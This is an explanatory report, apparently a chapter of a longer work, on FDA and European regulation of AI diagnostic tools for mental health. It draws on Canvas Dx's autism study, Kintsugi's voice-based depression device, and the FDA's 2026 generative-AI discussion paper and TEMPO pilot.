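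### Has the FDA authorised AI for mental health?

The FDA has contradicted itself on whether it has authorised any AI-enabled devices for mental health. In its briefing paper for the meeting, the *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), it wrote that none of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices it had authorised was for mental health uses. But Gupta's slides gave Canvas Dx, machine-learning software that helps doctors diagnose autism in young children, as an example of an authorised digital mental health diagnostic.

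A footnote in the briefing paper counts autism among mental illnesses for the purposes of the meeting, and the main text uses autism aids as an example of a mental health diagnostic. The broad statement is therefore wrong by the FDA's own definitions, though excluding autism from mental health would remove the conflict. The mistake may have occurred because the FDA regulates autism aids as neurological devices. Earlier editions of its public list of AI devices included the program in the neurology category under its original name, Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid.

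Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, opened the meeting with the narrower claim that no authorised device used *generative* AI for a mental health condition. That is consistent with the authorisation of Canvas Dx and still seems to be true. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker run by a company that sells a wellbeing app, counted 1,614 devices on the FDA's list dated September 4, 2026, and found no generative AI product for mental health among them.

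### Canvas Dx as a worked example

Canvas Dx is the closest thing to a precedent for a depression classifier, because it uses behavioural information to estimate whether someone has a condition defined in the DSM-5, although it doesn't analyse what patients write. It is for children aged 18 months to 6 years whose parents or doctor are already worried about their development. A parent answers a questionnaire and uploads two short home videos, which trained analysts score. The child's doctor fills in a second questionnaire. A machine learning model combines the answers and returns "positive", "negative" or no result.

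The FDA authorised it through the De Novo pathway in 2021 and set out the special controls in a regulation, 21 CFR 882.1491. The main ones are:

- **Clinical testing** against a reference method of diagnosis, with sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value and negative predictive value (the share of people with a negative result who don't have the condition).
- **Software testing**, with a technical description of the algorithm, an analysis of hazards and a cybersecurity assessment.
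- **Usability testing**, to show that the intended users can operate the device safely and correctly.
- **Labelling** that explains each output, reports the accuracy results and describes how the company chose its cut-offs.

The regulation sets no minimum accuracy. It also doesn't require a trial showing that children do better when their doctors use the device, so a company could satisfy every control without establishing clinical utility. FDA authorisation therefore supports several of the premises behind clinical use, but not necessarily the premise that acting on the output helps.

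Cognoa, the device's maker, funded the main study, *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder* (Megerian et al., 2022). The study recruited children with suspected developmental delay, the group the device is meant for, and 425 completed it. The reference standard for each child was a diagnosis that at least two independent specialists agreed on without knowing the device's output. The table reconstructs the results from the published figures.

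| Device output | Autism | No autism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| No result | 58 | 232 | 290 |
| Total | 122 | 303 | 425 |

Among the children who got a result, sensitivity was 98 percent and specificity 79 percent. About 81 percent of positive results and 98 percent of negative ones were correct. But the device gave no result for 68 percent of the children, and it flagged only 63 of the 122 children with autism (52 percent).

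The high share of children without a result would be a serious failure in a tool meant to replace specialists, but it is more defensible in an aid for family doctors. Children without a result go to a specialist, as they would have anyway, and specialists found at least one neurodevelopmental condition in 91 percent of them. About a third of families get an answer sooner. Megerian and colleagues reported the missing results prominently, which matters because it lets doctors decide whether a tool that usually gives no answer is worth the trouble.

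These results also show why the FDA cares so much about intended use. Autism was common in this study because everyone in it had a suspected delay. Suppose a company offered the same device to screen all toddlers, and 3 percent of those who got a result had autism. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only about 13 percent of the positive results would be correct.

### Kintsugi's attempt

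Kintsugi, a company in Berkeley, California, tried to get a device for depression through the same pathway. Its program analysed 20 seconds of speech for changes in tone, energy and rhythm. It ignored what people said, so it wasn't a language-based model in the usual sense, but regulators would ask most of the same questions about one.

The company's founder, Grace Chang, spoke at the November 2025 meeting. Her slides, *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, list four "pre-submission" meetings, where a company asks the FDA for advice before applying.

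| Year | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| 2022 | The De Novo pathway and the reference standard |
| 2023 | Indications for use, the reference standard, pilot results and the design of the pivotal study |
| 2024 | Lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity, the statistical plan, and how to settle diagnoses |
| 2025 | Clinical utility, and the design of studies on precision and human factors |

The reference standard came up at meetings in two consecutive years, which suggests that it is hard to agree on what counts as depression even when both sides want a structured interview. The pivotal study compared the program with the SCID-5, the current version of that interview. Each result was produced without access to the other.

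Kintsugi had not received regulatory authorisation when it closed in February 2026. In her closing letter, *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, Chang wrote that the company had spent $30 million and would release its work for anyone to use.

It isn't clear whether Kintsugi ever filed its application. Chang's slides describe the pivotal study as part of "its FDA De Novo submission", which suggests the submission existed, but the FDA's signed minutes of the same meeting call it "upcoming". The closing letter mentions having "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance", which could mean either. Since the company was still discussing in 2025 how to design two of its studies, it probably hadn't filed a complete application by November, though it could have done so in the three months before it closed.

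### Was the FDA too slow?

Chang argued that the science was ready and that the regulator had to move faster. Her company took seven years to get from a first prototype to clinical use, while, she noted, depression and suicide deaths kept rising. By her figures, only about 4 percent of US primary care visits include screening for depression, so even a tool that gave a result for only 65 percent of patients would increase screening about fifteenfold. She asked for more FDA staff time to shorten the wait between meetings, and for earlier coordination with Medicare, since payment may take years even after a device is authorised.

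We can check how much this would achieve using the accuracy target on her slides, which requires the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval to be at least 75 percent for both sensitivity and specificity. The table assumes 1,000 primary care patients, 100 of whom have depression, and a program that has a sensitivity and specificity of only 75 percent and gives no result for 35 percent of patients both with and without depression. It compares this program with giving every patient the PHQ-9, which has a sensitivity of 88 percent and a specificity of 85 percent.

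| | Voice program | PHQ-9 for everyone | PHQ-9 at 4% of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with depression flagged | 49 | 88 | about 4 |
| False alarms | 146 | 135 | about 5 |
| People with depression not flagged | 51 | 12 | about 96 |

Chang has a point if the real alternative is what doctors do now. A program that runs in the background of a phone call would flag about twelve times as many people with depression as a questionnaire that hardly anyone hands out. But a clinic that is willing to install new software and follow up 195 flags could probably also send its patients nine questions before their visit, and that would find far more people with slightly fewer false alarms. (The voice program might also do better than its minimum.)

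In her slides, she also makes a fair complaint about reference standards but overstates it. She gives the SCID-5 a kappa of 0.28, apparently to show that disagreement between clinicians limits how well any model can score. That figure comes from the DSM-5 field trials, in which clinicians didn't use the SCID's script, so the true limit is probably a good deal higher.

Some of the cost comes from the sample size needed to meet the target. A model with a measured sensitivity of 80 percent needs results for about 250 people with depression before the lower end of its confidence interval reaches 75 percent. If 35 percent of people get no result, the company has to recruit about 380 people with depression. In a sample where one patient in ten has depression, that means around 3,800 structured interviews, unless the company deliberately recruits extra cases.

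Other speakers at the meeting wanted the FDA to ask for more evidence. Diana Zuckerman of the NCHR, a health research centre, argued that the agency should require randomised trials for AI mental health devices. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen objected that the agency too often authorises products first and looks for problems later. He also warned that companies could use an authorisation to defend themselves when harmed customers tried to hold them responsible.

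The evidence on language-based models mostly supports keeping the requirements. In Ernala and colleagues' study, a test on only 29 people with sound diagnoses revealed failures that cross-validation had missed. But the need for strong evidence doesn't justify holding only four hours of formal meetings in four years. The FDA could keep the same standard of evidence and still answer questions more quickly. If it published its expectations for depression devices, the next company wouldn't need two meetings to discuss the reference standard.

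### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA took a step towards publishing expectations with its August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The agency states that the paper isn't guidance and doesn't set out what evidence companies should submit. The paper covers only generative AI, so it could apply to a classifier built on a large language model but wouldn't apply to one that counts words.

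*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies prepare FDA applications, explains how the FDA's paper would rate risk on two scales, independence and consequences. A cardiovascular risk score is "non-directive" information, and a depression score for a doctor would presumably be too. Urging a user to go to an emergency department is directive, and adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make it less so. Outputs for patients may count as riskier than outputs for professionals because patients can't easily check them.

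The FDA borrowed from the way doctors qualify in its approach to testing devices before release. The first step, which the agency calls benchmarking, would be similar to an exam. It would cover up to ten elements, including whether the device recognises emergencies, expresses uncertainty properly, gives the same answer when someone rephrases the input, and works equally well for different groups and dialects. Sending either too many or too few people to emergency care counts as a failure. The FDA would test the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, so a developer couldn't rely on the published scores of the underlying language model.

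Benchmarking can't show how a device does with real patients, so the FDA would follow it with "clinical confirmation". The paper lists five methods, in order of increasing rigour:

1. Running the device on past data from real patients.
2. Running it in a clinic without showing anybody the output.
3. Having trained actors play patients.
4. Having clinicians judge real cases.
5. A prospective study, which might be a randomised trial.

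Riskier devices would need the more rigorous methods, and some devices might not need a prospective study at all. For a depression classifier, the fourth method could be misleading if the clinicians only read the text given to the model. Both would miss illness that someone hides in writing, which is also a weakness of expert labels on social media posts. The clinicians would therefore have to interview the patients.

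### Less evidence before release, more afterwards

In the paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards, for example by repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for declining performance. This change could affect companies more than anything else in the paper.

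Innolitics strongly favours monitoring devices after release. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a device on one group of people, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring, it says, continues for as long as people use the device and catches failures nobody predicted. Innolitics would benefit commercially from an easier route to market, but its argument is a good one for models whose performance changes with language and platforms.

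Lenz, who advises device companies, doubts that the FDA will go through with it. The agency offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to accept it in practice.

A clinic that reviews only the patients a screening tool flags can't find the ones the tool misses. To measure sensitivity to within 10 percentage points, the clinic would need about 60 people with depression, chosen without regard to the model's output. If one patient in ten has depression, it would have to interview about 600 randomly chosen patients, and do so again whenever it suspected that performance had changed. Few companies would do that voluntarily. A trade of this kind makes sense only if the FDA requires the interviews and can withdraw the device when the results are bad.

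Monitoring is easier for a tool like Cerebral's crisis-message system, because staff read every message anyway and can report the ones it missed. The FDA could reasonably accept less evidence before release for tools whose missed cases will be found in routine use, and insist on more for other tools.

### How people responded

The FDA received more than 500 comments, and the commenters disagreed about the best approach, according to *GenAI*, a news report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth companies, wanted manufacturers to be accountable for their devices. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the group also asked for joint federal and state "sandboxes", in which companies can try out products under supervision, and for wider use of predetermined change control plans. These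 plans let the FDA approve certain future updates in advance, so companies don't have to apply again for each one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the agency to consider the experience of hospitals and clinics that have to fit these tools into complicated working days.

Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the attention to monitoring because current standards are looser than they should be. In her experience, vendors don't always make sure their products keep working well.

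The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the paper doesn't match levels of risk to amounts of evidence, or explain how those levels relate to the existing classes of device. The firm thinks formal guidance could be months or years away. After the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, the main guidance took several years, and companies learned what the agency would accept mainly from its decisions on individual devices. A developer planning a depression classifier today will probably also have to rely on individual decisions, and the one on Canvas Dx is among the few to learn from.

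### A pilot for devices without authorisation

The FDA is already testing early access in exchange for data in its TEMPO pilot. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, companies may offer an unauthorised device to patients in a new Medicare payment programme, which covers depression and anxiety among other conditions. In return, they collect data on how patients do and are expected to apply for authorisation later. The agency plans to select about ten US manufacturers for each of four groups of conditions. In July 2026, the FDA (2026) announced the first company selected.

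A company must provide evidence that its device is adequately safe and could reasonably be expected to help, along with performance goals and a statistical plan. The device must be used alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment and must not present a potential for serious risk.

A language-based model that tracks whether patients being treated for depression are getting worse might qualify for the pilot, and its data would be useful because there are few studies of monitoring. A tool that screens the general public for undiagnosed depression almost certainly wouldn't qualify, because the pilot is for patients already receiving care. A suicide risk alert might be too dangerous to include.

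The results warrant caution for two reasons. Companies may ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review, although the agency decides case by case. Also, if every patient in the programme uses the device, there will be no comparison group, so a company could wrongly credit its product with the kind of improvement that DISCOVER's no-feedback group showed.

### Evidence in the EU and the UK

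The EU asks for broadly similar evidence in a different form. Every manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation, which official guidance on software divides into three parts. The manufacturer must show that the output is validly associated with the condition, that the software processes its input correctly and reliably, and that it gives clinically relevant results in the intended patients. The first part would be hard to show for many language-based models, such as those that rely on first-person pronouns.

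A notified body checks the clinical evaluation of a depression flag in class IIa or higher. The Regulation sometimes allows a manufacturer to rely on published research or data from an equivalent device instead of a new clinical study, but a new kind of classifier may have no equivalent. Manufacturers must also keep collecting clinical data after release and update their evaluation.

Great Britain requires a clinical evaluation too, but usually without an outside check if the software is in class I. Stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale came into force in June 2025. A company that wants to sell to the National Health Service may face tougher questions from its customers than from the regulator. NICE, which advises the health service on what to use, asks how a digital tool performs compared with current care, though its evidence framework isn't law.

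### A typical study beside the requirements

The right-hand column combines what FDA staff and the advisory committee described with the controls for autism aids. Some good studies do better than the middle column on one or two items.

| Item | Typical social media study | Evidence for a diagnostic aid |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | A general aim, such as early detection | A named user, patient group and decision, with a study to match |
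| Participants | Users of one platform, with random users as controls | People like the intended patients, including those with similar complaints |
| Reference standard | A public statement of a diagnosis, or membership of a forum | A clinical diagnosis by a method defined in advance |
| What is tested | A model trained for the paper | The finished product, as doctors or patients will use it |
| Test data | Held-out users from the same collection | Patients recruited for the study |
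| Accuracy | F1, AUC or overall accuracy | Sensitivity, specificity, and positive and negative predictive value |
| People without a result | Left out because they post too little | Reported as one of the possible outputs |
| Existing assessments | No comparison | An account of what the device adds to current methods |
| Different groups | Seldom examined | Performance across the intended population |
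| Users | None | Tests of whether they operate and interpret it correctly |
| Software | Code, if the researchers share it | Description of the algorithm, hazard analysis and cybersecurity assessment |
| After release | Nothing | Monitoring, reports of harm and control of updates |
| Benefit to patients | Not measured | Not in the written controls for autism aids, though Kintsugi discussed clinical utility with the FDA |
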